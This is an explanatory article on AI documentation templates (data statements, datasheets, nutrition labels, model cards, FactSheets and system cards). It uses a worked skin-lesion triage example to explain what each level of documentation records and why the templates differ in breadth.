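# AI documentation from data cards to model cards to system cards: what each level requires and why the breadth varies

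## What AI documentation covers at four levels, and what counts as a dimension

AI documentation is the written record that people who build or use artificial intelligence keep of their datasets, their trained models and the products that contain them. Most of it consists of questionnaires with fixed headings, which developers fill in and often publish. The documents have many names, including datasheets, model cards, system cards and fact sheets. The idea comes from older industries, where electronic components ship with datasheets listing their operating characteristics and cereal packets carry nutrition labels. Researchers began to propose such forms for AI in 2018, and companies, standards bodies and lawmakers have since taken them up.

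*Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviews 39 publications and counts an average of 5 topics, or "dimensions", in forms for data, 7 in forms for models and 8 in forms for systems. One would expect this increase, because a system contains models and models come from data. However, the broadest form for data covers 31 topics. Whether documentation really broadens as its subject grows, and why a dataset would need 31 topics, depends on what each kind of form is for and on what one counts as a topic.

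### Dataset, model, system and use

Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), a draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a dataset as a collection of data in a shared format, and an AI dataset as one that someone intends to use to train or test a model. A trained model consists of an architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations, and parameters, which are the numbers set during training. A system is one or more models plus whatever makes them usable, such as a screen, a filter or a store of past results. Use is what a particular person or organisation does with the system.

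An invented example shows why each level gets its own document. A software company sells clinics a tool that sorts patients' skin photographs by urgency, so people with suspicious moles see a dermatologist first.

The company starts with a dataset of 40,000 labelled photographs. Did the patients agree to this use of their pictures? How many of the photographs show dark skin? Did a biopsy confirm each diagnosis, or did a doctor judge from the picture? These questions are about the whole collection and how it was made, so they can't be answered from any single photograph. According to *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* (2021), most public collections of skin images had no labels for Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale dermatologists use for the skin's response to sunlight. The researchers labelled 16,577 images themselves and found far more light skin than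 dark. Google Research's *SCIN*, another collection of skin photographs, includes its distribution of skin types, partly reported by the people pictured and partly estimated by dermatologists.

Suppose the data card shows that one photograph in ten is of dark skin. That is a reason to worry, but finding the error rate requires running the trained model on test photographs. Say the company tests it on 1,000 melanomas, 900 on light skin and 100 on dark, and the model flags 855 of the 900 and 70 of the 100. It has then caught 92.5% overall, but 95% on light skin and 70% on dark. Reporting results by group is called disaggregated evaluation, and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) makes it central to its template. The model card should also explain how the model scores a condition that was absent from its training photographs. Uneven accuracy is a realistic worry,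 because the network in the 2021 skin-image study was most accurate on skin types similar to those in its training data.

The company has added several components around the model, between the patient's phone and the nurse's screen. An upload page compresses the picture, a quality check rejects blurred or dark ones, and another piece of software turns the model's scores into a queue. A reader can't learn from the model card what happens to a patient whose photograph fails the quality check, whether the nurse sees the score or only the order of names, or how long the company keeps the pictures, because the same model could be used in a different product that handles these things differently. One real example is Google's *Derm Foundation Model*, a skin-image model that has its own model card and that Google offers to other firms as a base for their own tools.

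A more general reason to document the system separately is that safe components can make an unsafe system, and a safe system can sometimes contain unsafe components. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM Research, makes this point and gives the example of a speech translation service that chains models for speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis. In the clinic, the model might be accurate and the quality check might work as designed. But if the check more often rejects pictures of dark skin in poor light, and rejected pictures go to the bottom of the queue, the patients it rejects wait longest, and neither component's own test results would reveal this.

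At the level of use, the supplier no longer has the answers because each clinic decides how to use the tool. One clinic may let it set the order of appointments while a doctor still looks at every picture, and another may close low-scoring cases without anyone looking. *AI Usage Cards* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) reduces this level to three questions: where and how someone used AI, whether humans approved its output, and who is responsible for the result. Wahle and colleagues wrote the card for scientists who generate text, code or ideas with AI, and expect other fields to adapt it. For the clinic, the third question would include who is accountable to a patient with melanoma who waited six weeks to be seen.

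The line between model and system is less settled than the example suggests. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of an AI model. Many did not clearly separate the two. For today's neural networks, they propose that the model is the trained parameters and architecture, and that everything else, including the interface, belongs to the system. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, similarly states that a model is not a system on its own and needs further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission infers that an AI agent will typically be a system, since it usually has some form of interface.

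Responsibility can depend on the boundary between model and system. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of an application called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted the system's developer rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the output. The NIST draft's definition of a model excludes safety filters that run on the model's output, even though companies often ship the two together. Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST found no principled basis for including some of these components and excluding others. They leave documentation of whole systems to future work because they consider practice there less mature.

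Not everyone uses the same four levels. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), an international standard, covers datasets, models and systems, but its outermost level is context, with headings for labour practices, consumer needs and the environment. This level is broader than one clinic's account of how it used a tool.

### Who reads the documents, and what they decide

In the 2024 review, developers account for 61% of the audiences that the forms address, followed by decision makers (16%), compliance officers (13%) and end users (11%). Each group has different decisions to make, and those decisions explain much of what goes into the forms.

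A data card mostly helps a developer decide whether to train or test on the data. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) name dataset creators as a second main audience. They want creators to read every question before collecting any data, while they can still change the plan. For example, a team that reads a question about consent at that stage can still ask the patients, whereas by the day of release it could only report that it hadn't.

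Mitchell and colleagues list seven kinds of reader for a model card, including developers who compare the model with their own, software engineers who design a product around its predictions, organisations deciding whether to adopt it, and policymakers who want to know how it may fail people. People affected by the model are also on the list, and they might use the card to seek a remedy. For example, a patient who waited too long could point to the 70% figure for dark skin if the company had published it.

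The clinic's manager is a buyer, and needs the system card more than the other two. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that for any organisation that adopts or builds on someone else's model, the risk depends on the system around the model, which a model card does not describe. An auditor or regulator reads the system card to check whether the product meets its requirements. The patients may make their decision before anyone else. A compliance expert interviewed for *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), a design for documenting uses of AI, thought that one part of the card could help people choose whether to hand over their data.

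One document rarely suits all readers. An engineer wants a table of error rates by skin type, which may mean little to a patient. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, therefore recommends disclosure at several levels of detail, from a short label for the general public to confidential information for government. Under the NIST draft, public documents would likewise contain less than those for customers, regulators or a company's own staff, particularly where trade secrets or personal data are involved. So the length of a published card reflects its intended readers as well as the complexity of what it describes.

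### Templates, completed cards and the unit of counting

A template is a blank form, and a completed card is what a developer has written into it about a particular dataset, model or system. The two can differ considerably. Gebru and colleagues, for example, tell dataset creators to leave out questions that do not apply, including a whole run of them if the data has nothing to do with people. The same template would therefore yield completed cards of different lengths for a collection of leaf photographs and the clinic's collection of skin photographs.

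Breadth is the number of topics a document covers, and depth is how much it contains on each. NTIA found that published cards varied widely in both, although they often cited the same template, by Mitchell and colleagues. Meta's card for its LLaMA language model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from a web collection called CCNet and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. Meta described the data for the successor, Llama 2, only as a new mix of publicly available data that excluded data from Meta's products and services. Both cards cover training data, so a count of topics would score them equally on that point, but only the LLaMA card lists the data's sources. NTIA adds that an outsider often cannot tell whether such a gap comes from an executive's decision or from the nature of the system.

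Templates group related prompts under headings, and a prompt is a single question or field. In the model card template, the heading "Intended Use" has three prompts: primary intended uses, primary intended users and out-of-scope use cases. For the skin tool, the company might write that the model ranks photographs of adults by urgency, that it is for clinics with a dermatologist on call, and that nobody should use it to diagnose. The 2024 review calls the topics it counts "dimensions" and describes a dimension as a measure of the breadth of topics in a form. That description does not make clear whether a dimension is a heading, a prompt or something in between, so "Intended Use" could count as one dimension or three.

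The choice of what counts as a dimension makes a large difference to the total. Amironesei and Dunietz number every field in their forms, which makes the fields easy to count. They call top-level headings "root fields", and the dataset form has seven: identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights and restrictions, composition and provenance, evaluation, maintenance and monitoring, and governance. Most of the detail sits in subfields. For example, composition and provenance has a subfield for data enhancement, which contains one for annotation, which contains one for the annotators. Here are the totals for the default dataset and model forms in the draft.

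| Unit counted | Dataset form | Model form |
|---|---|---|
| Root fields only | 7 | 8 |
| Fields one step below the root | 41 | 45 |
| All fields at every depth | 71 | 71 |

The model form has slightly more root fields than the dataset form, much as the averages in the 2024 review suggest, but the two have the same total number of fields. The total of 71 for models is itself debatable, because the model form calls for a dataset form for each dataset used in training or evaluation. Under the draft, a link to each dataset form is preferable to a copy where feasible. If the skin-tool company trained on one dataset, tested on another and pasted both dataset forms in full into its model card, the card could have 213 fields.

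It is also unclear what counts as a dimension in the usage card. Wahle and colleagues use "dimension" for their three principles, transparency, integrity and accountability, but their card has six blocks, each with six or seven subcategories. A reviewer could therefore justify counting 3, 6 or about 40 dimensions. The same problem affects the comparison between a dataset form with 31 dimensions and one with 5. The longer form may cover subjects that the shorter one leaves out, or it may divide much the same subjects more finely, and the totals alone do not show which.

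## The first templates for datasets and models, 2018 to 2019

Three templates for datasets and one for models appeared within a year. Gebru and colleagues posted the first draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* in March 2018, and the Dataset Nutrition Label followed in May. Data statements came out that December, and Mitchell and colleagues presented model cards at a conference in January 2019. FactSheets, for whole AI services, also dates from 2018. Datasheets are for any dataset, while data statements cover only language data and the first Nutrition Label handled only tables.

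### Data statements for language

Language software tends to work best for people who speak or write like the people in its training data. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) therefore proposed that researchers describe those people whenever they publish or use a dataset of text or speech. Papers usually described the labels and named the source of the text, but rarely described who wrote or labelled it. Surveys of two conferences found that between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language, which always appeared to be English.

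Bender and Friedman illustrate the danger with an invented example. A hospital in the American Midwest builds a tool that monitors Twitter for signs of infectious disease, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adapts it to local tweets. One component, made by another company, filters out tweets that are not in English, but its developers trained it only on edited American and British text. It misclassifies many of the Abuja tweets as non-English and discards them. Doctors there order unnecessary tests, and finding the cause takes a long investigation. With a description of the component's training data, the hospital's IT staff could have noticed the mismatch before they switched the tool on.

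A data statement has nine elements. "Speaker" here includes anyone who wrote the text, and an annotator is a person who adds labels or transcribes speech.

| Element | What the writer describes |
|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Which texts are in the dataset, and why |
| Language variety | A standard code such as en-US, and a description in words |
| Speaker demographic | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, number of speakers, any disordered speech |
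| Annotator demographic | The first five of these for the annotators, plus their relevant training |
| Speech situation | Time and place, spoken or written, scripted or spontaneous, live or delayed exchange, intended audience |
| Text characteristics | Genre and topic |
| Recording quality | Equipment and conditions, for audio and video |
| Other | Anything else of relevance, such as who selected the texts |
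| Provenance appendix | The data statements of any datasets that went into this one |

The statement describes the annotators because their background affects how they interpret text. One of the two worked examples covers about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech. Sixteen of the annotators were experts, 13 women and 3 men, most of them native speakers of Danish with informal training in critical race theory and gender studies. Another 1,065 were crowdworkers, about whom the researchers knew little beyond their country of residence. The statement also reports that about 23% of the tweets were reactions to one Australian television cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*. A developer who wants to detect hate speech in general would need to know that, because software trained on these tweets may have learned patterns specific to arguments about the show.

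The other example describes 49 video interviews with staff of the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda. Recording quality matters for these interviews, and the statement mentions high-definition equipment, offices without soundproofing and some background noise. For the tweets, the recording quality element is marked "N/A". So even a template for a single kind of data has elements that apply to only some of the datasets it covers.

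The provenance appendix can make a data statement much longer. If a researcher merges five older collections into a new one, the new statement should include the statements for all five. To keep papers that merely use a dataset readable, Bender and Friedman also designed a short form of 60 to 100 words that refers readers to the long form. They estimate that the long form takes two or three hours to write once the writer has the information. Collecting it can take much longer, especially when there are many speakers.

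Bender and Friedman also imagined how their proposal could do harm. If the field's main association made a standard data statement compulsory, reviewers might reject submissions with missing or incomplete statements, leading to fewer papers from under-represented regions. Researchers might also create fewer new datasets because it would be easier to reuse an old one and copy its statement. They therefore recommended wide use before any standardisation and called their list of elements a starting point.

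### The Dataset Nutrition Label

*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposes a label for a different reader, a data specialist with little time to choose among several datasets. In the paper's small online survey, 47% of respondents reported doing some analysis of the data before building a model, and 74% worked in organisations without explicit best practices for such analysis. The label would give a quick overview of a dataset, and software would produce as much of the label as possible.

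The label consists of modules, which its maker can include or leave out. Only the metadata module is compulsory. It has twelve fields, among them the file format, the licence, the size of the dataset and the percentage of missing cells. Holland and colleagues built a prototype with seven modules for *Dollars for Docs*, a database from the newsroom ProPublica that lists payments by drug and device companies to American doctors and teaching hospitals. Besides the metadata, the modules are:

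- **Provenance:** the source of the data, its authors' contact details and its version history.
- **Variables:** a description in words of each column.
- **Statistics:** simple summaries of each column, which show, for example, that the drug Xarelto was the most frequent product in a sample of 500 rows.
- **Pair plots:** a chart of the relation between any two columns that the reader selects.
- **Probabilistic model:** artificial data from a statistical model of the table, which helps with rare cases, such as a drug with few recorded payments.
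- **Ground truth correlations:** a comparison with outside data that the label's maker trusts, such as a census.

The last module compares the dataset with a benchmark to help reveal problems that a description of the columns would miss. A model trained on a table with no column for race may still treat racial groups differently, because another column, such as the postcode, carries much the same information. The prototype therefore uses the 2010 US census as a benchmark and compares it with payments by postcode. It shows a slight positive correlation between payments and the white share of the population, and a slight negative one for rural areas. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed benchmark could make the module useless or even harmful, and suggest making labels for the benchmark datasets too.

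How much a label contains depends heavily on the number of columns in the table, even though the number of modules stays the same. The variables module needs one description per column. The number of column pairs grows faster, from 45 for a table with 10 columns to 19,900 for one with 200. Holland and colleagues avoid printing a chart for every pair by putting the label on a web page, where the reader picks a pair from a menu.

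The prototype covers only tables with fewer than 10,000 rows. It has no module on consent or privacy, although Holland and colleagues list one among possible additions. They describe their seven modules as examples, not an exhaustive list.

Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022) redesigned the label in *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* after data practitioners told them that no single fixed label could serve everyone who uses a dataset. People usually have a particular purpose in mind and look for problems that bear on it. The reader now selects a use and a type of prediction, and the label shows the relevant alerts, coloured by whether there is a known way to mitigate the problem. Chmielinski and colleagues set the statistical modules aside for the time being and borrowed many questions from *Datasheets for Datasets* for the general description of the dataset. They also extended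 the project beyond tabular data and were preparing labels for two collections of melanoma images.

With this design, a developer building the clinic's skin tool would not have to read about problems that matter only for other uses, such as research on rare rashes. But someone has to foresee each use, and Chmielinski and colleagues concede that harms from a use missing from the label could go unnoticed.

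### Datasheets for Datasets

Datasheets had to suit any dataset, from weather records to faces, so their questions are more general than those in a data statement. Gebru and colleagues modelled them on the datasheets for electronic components, which vary greatly in length. The examples in their 2018 draft include a 2-page datasheet for resistors and a 56-page one for a family of microcontrollers. They expected datasheets for datasets to be 3 to 5 pages long.

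The questions changed considerably between the first draft and the final text, which appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in December 2021. Both versions have seven sections, but one is different.

| Section | Questions in March 2018 | Questions in December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 5 | 4 |
| Composition | 8 | 16 |
| Collection process | 8 | 12 |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 5 | 4 |
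| Uses | – | 6 |
| Distribution | 5 | 7 |
| Maintenance | 8 | 8 |
| Legal and ethical considerations | 9 | – |
| Total | 48 | 57 |

The usual figure of 57 questions therefore comes from the final text. It includes "Any other comments?", which ends each of the seven sections, and without these the total is 50. Both counts cover only main questions, many of which have several follow-ups. For example, the question on whether a dataset depends on outside resources is followed by questions on whether those resources will stay available, whether an official archive exists and whether any fees or licences apply.

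Much of the growth in the composition and collection sections came from breaking up the legal and ethical section. Gebru and colleagues tested the draft with product teams at two large American technology companies and found that the teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions when these were grouped with the relevant stage of work. A question on consent now appears with the questions on data collection. The researchers also worked with lawyers, who advised against asking directly about regulatory compliance. The 2018 draft included a question on whether the dataset complied with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In the final version, creators instead report facts relevant to compliance, such as whether people agreed to the use of their data, without having to make a legal judgement.

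Datasheets and Nutrition Labels also take opposite views of automation. Holland and colleagues wanted software to fill in as much as possible, because busy people skip manual work, whereas Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the process because they wanted creators to think about their choices while writing. Each group is probably right about different questions. Software can count missing values more reliably than a person, but it can't find out why somebody collected the data or whether the subjects knew about it.

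Gebru and colleagues wrote in their 2018 draft that their questions were not definitive, and in the final version they describe them as not "intended to be prescriptive". They expect datasheets to vary with the field and the organisation. A company that trains a private model may have little use for questions about public release. For language data, they suggest adding Bender and Friedman's questions.

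### The skip rules

A general template needs a way to drop questions that don't apply. In the 2018 draft, five questions in the legal and ethical section each had their own condition, such as "If it relates to people". Later versions replaced these conditions with a single question, "Does the dataset relate to people?", which appears in both the composition and collection sections. If the answer is no, the creator may skip the rest of that section.

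Each of the two worked datasheets in the January 2020 text has 59 questions, including the test, which has its own space for an answer. The final text words the test as an instruction, which leaves 57 questions. Microsoft hosts a copy of the list that still words it as a question.

Eight questions depend on the answer, three in the composition section and five in the collection section. For the clinic's collection of skin photographs, the company would have to answer all of them:

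- **Subpopulations:** does the dataset identify groups, for example by age or gender, and how large is each? The company would report skin types here.
- **Identifiability:** could someone recognise a person, directly or in combination with other data? A tattoo next to a mole might be enough.
- **Sensitive data:** does the dataset contain, for example, health, financial or biometric data? Photographs of moles are health data.
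- **Source:** did the data come from the people themselves or from a third party, such as a hospital archive?
- **Notice:** did the patients know about the collection, and what exactly did the notice say?
- **Consent:** did they agree to the collection and use, and in what words?
- **Revocation:** if they agreed, can they change their minds later or exclude certain uses?
- **Impact analysis:** has anyone studied how the dataset and its use might affect them?

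A ninth question, in the maintenance section, is about limits on how long the creator may keep data about people. A botanist with a collection of leaf photographs could skip all nine, leaving 41 of the 50 questions. The preprocessing section has another skip rule. If the botanist has not cleaned, labelled or otherwise altered the photographs, they can skip two more questions, leaving 39.

By this count, data about people adds less than a quarter to the botanist's 41 questions. The work probably grows by a larger share, because some of the answers are long. For notice and consent, the creator should reproduce or link to the exact text that people saw, and an impact analysis can be a substantial project in itself.

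Gebru and colleagues recommend reading "relates to people" broadly, so that it covers any text people wrote. Dataset creators then have to answer the extra questions for almost every language dataset, including a collection of film reviews.

### Two worked datasheets

One of the two example datasheets by Gebru and colleagues describes a collection of film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee of Cornell University released in 2002. The later version 2.0 contained 2,000 reviews, each marked as positive or negative, and researchers use the collection to train software to recognise opinions. The other datasheet describes *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people in the news, used to test whether software can tell if two pictures show the same person. Gebru and colleagues created neither dataset. They filled in the datasheets from published sources and chose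 these two datasets largely because the creators had documented them well.

The answers to most of the people questions can be set side by side.

| Question | Faces | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Public websites | An internet newsgroup |
| Sensitive data | Nothing confidential, since it came from news stories | Names and email addresses in the raw form, already public |
| Notice | Unknown | No |
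| Consent | No | No |
| Revocation | No | Not applicable |
| Impact analysis | Unknown | Not applicable |

Nobody in either dataset consented, but the answer to the question about revoking consent is "no" for one and "not applicable" for the other, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the datasets differ on this point. In the faces datasheet, the answer to whether people were notified is "unknown", although according to the answer on revocation, nobody explicitly informed the people in the pictures. The question on sensitive data includes racial origin and biometric data among its examples, but the answer for the faces covers only confidentiality. The template's designers gave these uneven answers for unusually well-documented datasets, so other people can be expected to give uneven answers too.

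The question about subpopulations produced the most useful answer. A later study using crowdworkers' labels found that 77.5% of the people in the faces collection were male, 83.5% were White, and 1.57% were 20 or younger. A developer can see from those figures that good results on this collection may not carry over to women, children or people of other races. Gebru and colleagues advise against using the collection for high-stakes purposes such as law enforcement, though elsewhere in the datasheet they rate the risk of harm as minimal because the photographs were already public.

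The faces datasheet runs to six pages and the film-review datasheet to four. Both datasets relate to people, so the skip rule can't explain the difference. Some of the extra length comes from tables of demographic figures, but much of it covers technical matters: seven steps from news photograph to finished image, two permitted ways of training, and formulas for reporting accuracy. The faces datasheet also lists possible biases. For example, the software that found the faces rarely detected people in profile, so the collection has few side views. A complicated processing history can therefore lengthen a datasheet even when the number of questions stays the same.

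### The nine sections of the model card

Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards to complement dataset documents, and expected each card to come with a datasheet, data statement or Nutrition Label for the model's data. Details about annotators, such as their instructions and pay, belong in the dataset's document. The model card has nine sections, and its one-page summary lists 22 prompts under six of them.

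| Section | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | 9 | Developer, date, version, type, training method, references, citation, licence, contact |
| Intended use | 3 | Main uses, main users, uses out of scope |
| Factors | 2 | What could change performance, and what the developer tested |
| Metrics | 3 | Performance measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | 3 | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing |
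| Training data | – | The same details as for test data, where possible |
| Quantitative analyses | 2 | Results for single groups and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | – | Sensitive data, effects on human life, mitigations, risks, problematic uses |
| Caveats and recommendations | – | Anything left over, such as groups missing from the tests |

The three sections without prompts still have content. The paper's fuller description of ethical considerations has five prompts, and counting them would bring the total to 27.

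Like a datasheet, a model card covers suitable and unsuitable uses. Intended use is more specific for models, because a trained model already does one particular thing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest warnings such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). They compare these to the warnings on toys, and encourage developers to point readers to a better model for the excluded use if there is one.

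The sections on factors, metrics and results depend on running a model, and they build on one another. They have no real counterpart in the final datasheet. The 2018 draft included questions on recommended evaluation measures and on the first experiments with the data, but Gebru and colleagues later dropped them.

A factor is anything that might affect how well the model works. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and environments such as a dimly lit room. The developer lists the factors that seem relevant and those tested, and explains any difference. One of their example cards, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, includes skin type, race, lens, lighting and humidity among the relevant factors. The results cover only gender and age, because the test dataset, a collection of celebrity photographs called CelebA, had no labels for the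 others. More careful work on the model cannot fill gaps in a model card caused by missing dataset labels.

Metrics are the measures of success, and the choice among them matters more than it may seem. Suppose that the company tests its skin tool on the 1,000 melanomas from before, of which the model flags 925, and on 9,000 photographs of harmless moles, of which it flags 900. Four error rates follow from these results:

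- The false negative rate is the share of melanomas that the model misses: 75 of 1,000, or 7.5%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless moles that it flags: 900 of 9,000, or 10%.
- The false discovery rate is the share of flagged photographs that are harmless: 900 of 1,825, or about 49%.
- The false omission rate is the share of unflagged photographs that are melanomas: 75 of 8,175, or about 0.9%.

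A patient with a melanoma cares most about the first rate. The third may matter more to the dermatologist, who will find that half of the cases flagged as urgent are harmless. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all four rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized. All four depend on the decision threshold, the score above which the model flags a photograph. A lower threshold catches more melanomas but produces more false alarms. For cards on the web, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a slider that lets readers try other thresholds.

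The smile detector shows why the rates should also appear by group. Its false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other groups, so more of the smiles it detects in older men are errors. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate, so it misses more of their smiles. A single accuracy figure would not show either difference.

The second example card covers two versions of a model that rates how toxic an online comment is. The first version performed poorly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth performed much more evenly. A card for the first version would therefore mislead anyone who uses the fifth, and Mitchell and colleagues want an updated card with every release. The company behind the model kept its training data private, so the card's training data section gives only the general sources and the definition of a toxic comment. The template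 requires only basic details in such cases.

Like the datasheet questions, the nine sections are "not intended to be complete or exhaustive", and developers may adapt them to the model and its readers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it. They doubt that any standard format could soon prevent misleading results, and they also recommend outside audits.

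### How results multiply

Results for single groups, which Mitchell and colleagues call unitary, can hide a failure that affects only people who belong to two groups at once. They illustrate this with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of not hiring Black women. The court found no discrimination because the company hired women as secretaries and Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so Black women got neither kind of job.

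The same can happen with the skin tool. In a test with 100 melanomas from each of four groups, the model might catch 95 among men with light skin, 75 among women with light skin, 75 among men with dark skin and 95 among women with dark skin. It would then catch 85% for men, for women, for light skin and for dark skin. Only separate results for each combination of sex and skin tone would show that the model misses a quarter of the melanomas in two of the groups. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for intersectional results, which cover combinations of two or more factors.

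The number of results increases quickly. Suppose the company distinguishes 3 skin types, 2 sexes and 4 age bands. There are 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 single-group results. Pairing the factors adds 3 × 2 = 6 combinations of skin type and sex, 3 × 4 = 12 of skin type and age, and 2 × 4 = 8 of sex and age, or 26 in all. Combining all three factors adds another 3 × 2 × 4 = 24, for a total of 59.

A shortcut gives the same total. For each factor, one can either choose a category or ignore the factor, which gives (3 + 1) × (2 + 1) × (4 + 1) = 60 combinations. One of these ignores every factor and is the overall result, which leaves 59. If the company also compares two kinds of phone camera, the total rises to 179. The template still has nine sections, and only two prompts cover all these numbers.

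Each result may also consist of several figures. Reporting the four error rates for all 35 single-group and pairwise results would take 140 figures. Mitchell and colleagues also want confidence intervals where possible, to indicate how much chance might have affected a result. Adding an upper and a lower limit for every rate would bring the total to 420.

The intervals are especially important because dividing the data into more groups makes each group smaller. The company's original test included only 100 melanomas on dark skin. Dividing them by sex and age band gives eight groups of about 12 patients each. If the model catches 9 of 12, the result is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 91%. The company could not tell whether the model is nearly useless for that group or almost as good as it is for everyone else. Very small groups also make it easier to identify people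 in the test data, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest privacy techniques to prevent that.

All of this is hard to fit into the one or two pages they intended for a card. Their own examples fit on a page each, but the smile detector has only two genders and two age groups. That makes four single-group and four pairwise results, each with four error rates, and a few small charts can hold the 32 figures. For the skin tool, a table with 35 rows and four columns would take up most of a page, and the company would still have to describe intended use and training data. Keeping only the nine single-group results would make the card short, but a reader could not find out whether the tool fails older women more often than older men.

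## Templates for whole systems and for the use of AI, 2019 to 2023

Datasheets and model cards describe the parts of an AI product, but most customers deal only with the finished product. IBM Research proposed FactSheets to document the finished product, in a 2019 paper in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*. Systems engineers, Meta, and researchers who study automated decisions in areas such as criminal justice later produced other templates for whole systems. In 2023, two groups designed cards for a further level, the use of a system.

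### FactSheets

Matthew Arnold and colleagues modelled FactSheets on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document common in telecommunications and transport. The supplier declares that its product meets a given standard, usually based on its own tests. Such declarations are often voluntary, unlike certification, which requires testing by an outside body. In the United States, for example, manufacturers of many consumer products may declare compliance themselves, but children's products must pass tests at an approved laboratory.

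A FactSheet describes an AI service, a function that customers use over the internet, such as converting speech to text. The supplier fills it in, mainly for software developers who build the service into their own products. The supplier's team consists mostly of data scientists, while these developers may know little about machine learning and see only the service's inputs and outputs. The proposed FactSheet has 40 main questions in five categories, not counting the "Other comments?" at the end of each category.

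| Category | Main questions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | 11 | Supplier, outputs, methods, development team, intended use, how customers use the service |
| Basic performance | 5 | Test data, methods and results, speed, tests by third parties |
| Safety | 11 | Known biases, consent, explanations, fairness, changes in the data over time |
| Security | 5 | Possible attacks, unsuitable applications, storage of user data, plans for a breach |
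| Lineage | 8 | Training datasets, training methods, dates of updates |

Arnold and colleagues completed a FactSheet for an invented fingerprint service. A lock manufacturer uses the service for doors in call centres, where an employee types in a number and presses a finger on a sensor, and the service accepts or rejects the attempt. Its equal error rate is 3.7%, which means that at one setting it wrongly rejects 3.7% of genuine attempts and wrongly accepts 3.7% of impostors. A stricter setting that accepts 1% of impostors rejects 6% of genuine attempts, and one that keeps out every impostor in the test rejects 12.4%. The manufacturer can see from these figures how many employees tighter security would wrongly keep out.

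The safety answers are less useful. The supplier admits that the service works worse for children and for people with a history of manual labour, and that it offers them no redress. In the fairness section, however, it reports no systematic differences between groups, based on a test of its own employees and other office workers in the building. This test could hardly have detected a problem with the fingerprints of manual workers. The supplier answers "Proprietary" when asked how it monitors the service for declining performance, and the template allows this answer.

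A declaration of conformity also needs a standard to conform to, and most of these topics had none. Arnold and colleagues did not want suppliers to choose their own measures and test conditions, because suppliers could pick flattering ones. But they knew of no standard test for some properties, such as how well a service copes when its data changes. They proposed that FactSheets be voluntary at first and expected competition between suppliers to encourage their use. Without agreed tests, a FactSheet is a structured disclosure rather than a declaration of conformity. The disclosure would at least be lasting, since suppliers could add test results but not remove them, and any change to the service would require a new version.

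### Why a service made of several models needs its own document

Suppose the three model cards for a speech translation service report that speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis handle 95%, 95% and 99% of sentences correctly. If the models' errors were independent, the whole service would get 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 89%, of sentences right.

Even that figure may be too high, because the developers of the translation model probably tested it on clean written text, but this service gives it transcribed speech, perhaps without punctuation. If it translates only 85% of the transcribed sentences correctly, the total falls to about 80%. No model card contains this number because it depends on the combination of models, so the supplier has to test the whole chain. The same goes for delay, which adds up across the three models and could make a conversation awkward even if each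 model is fast.

If the models come from different companies, Arnold and colleagues suggest that each company would ideally write a FactSheet for its own component, and the company that combines the components would include those FactSheets in a complete one, along with any further information. They expected companies to pass their customers' demands on to their suppliers, as shops do with manufacturers.

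In 2020, Shadab and Salado proposed a template for describing the interfaces of AI systems, the points where a system exchanges information with users or other software. According to a 2024 review by Stefan Arnold and colleagues, the template describes whether AI systems can work together and whether a component can move to another product. It also extends FactSheets with aspects of autonomy. Interfaces matter for the fingerprint service because it accepts images of 500 dots per inch from optical sensors and gives extremely poor results with images from other types of sensor. A manufacturer that switched to another type might still get a yes or a no each time, with no sign that many of the answers were wrong.

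Meta's system cards, which date from 2022, explain content ranking, the process that determines which posts a person sees first. *Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández‑Llorca and colleagues, 2024) compared them with six other ways of documenting AI models, systems and services. Meta's were the least technical of the seven, the only ones presented as an interactive web page, and the only ones mainly for end users.

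### System cards as the result of an audit

*System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) uses the term "system card" for a summary of audit results rather than a supplier's own account. Internal or external auditors examine a system against 56 criteria, and the card shows the results as coloured segments of a circle, from red for the worst to green for the best. AI laboratories later used the same name for reports on their own models and products.

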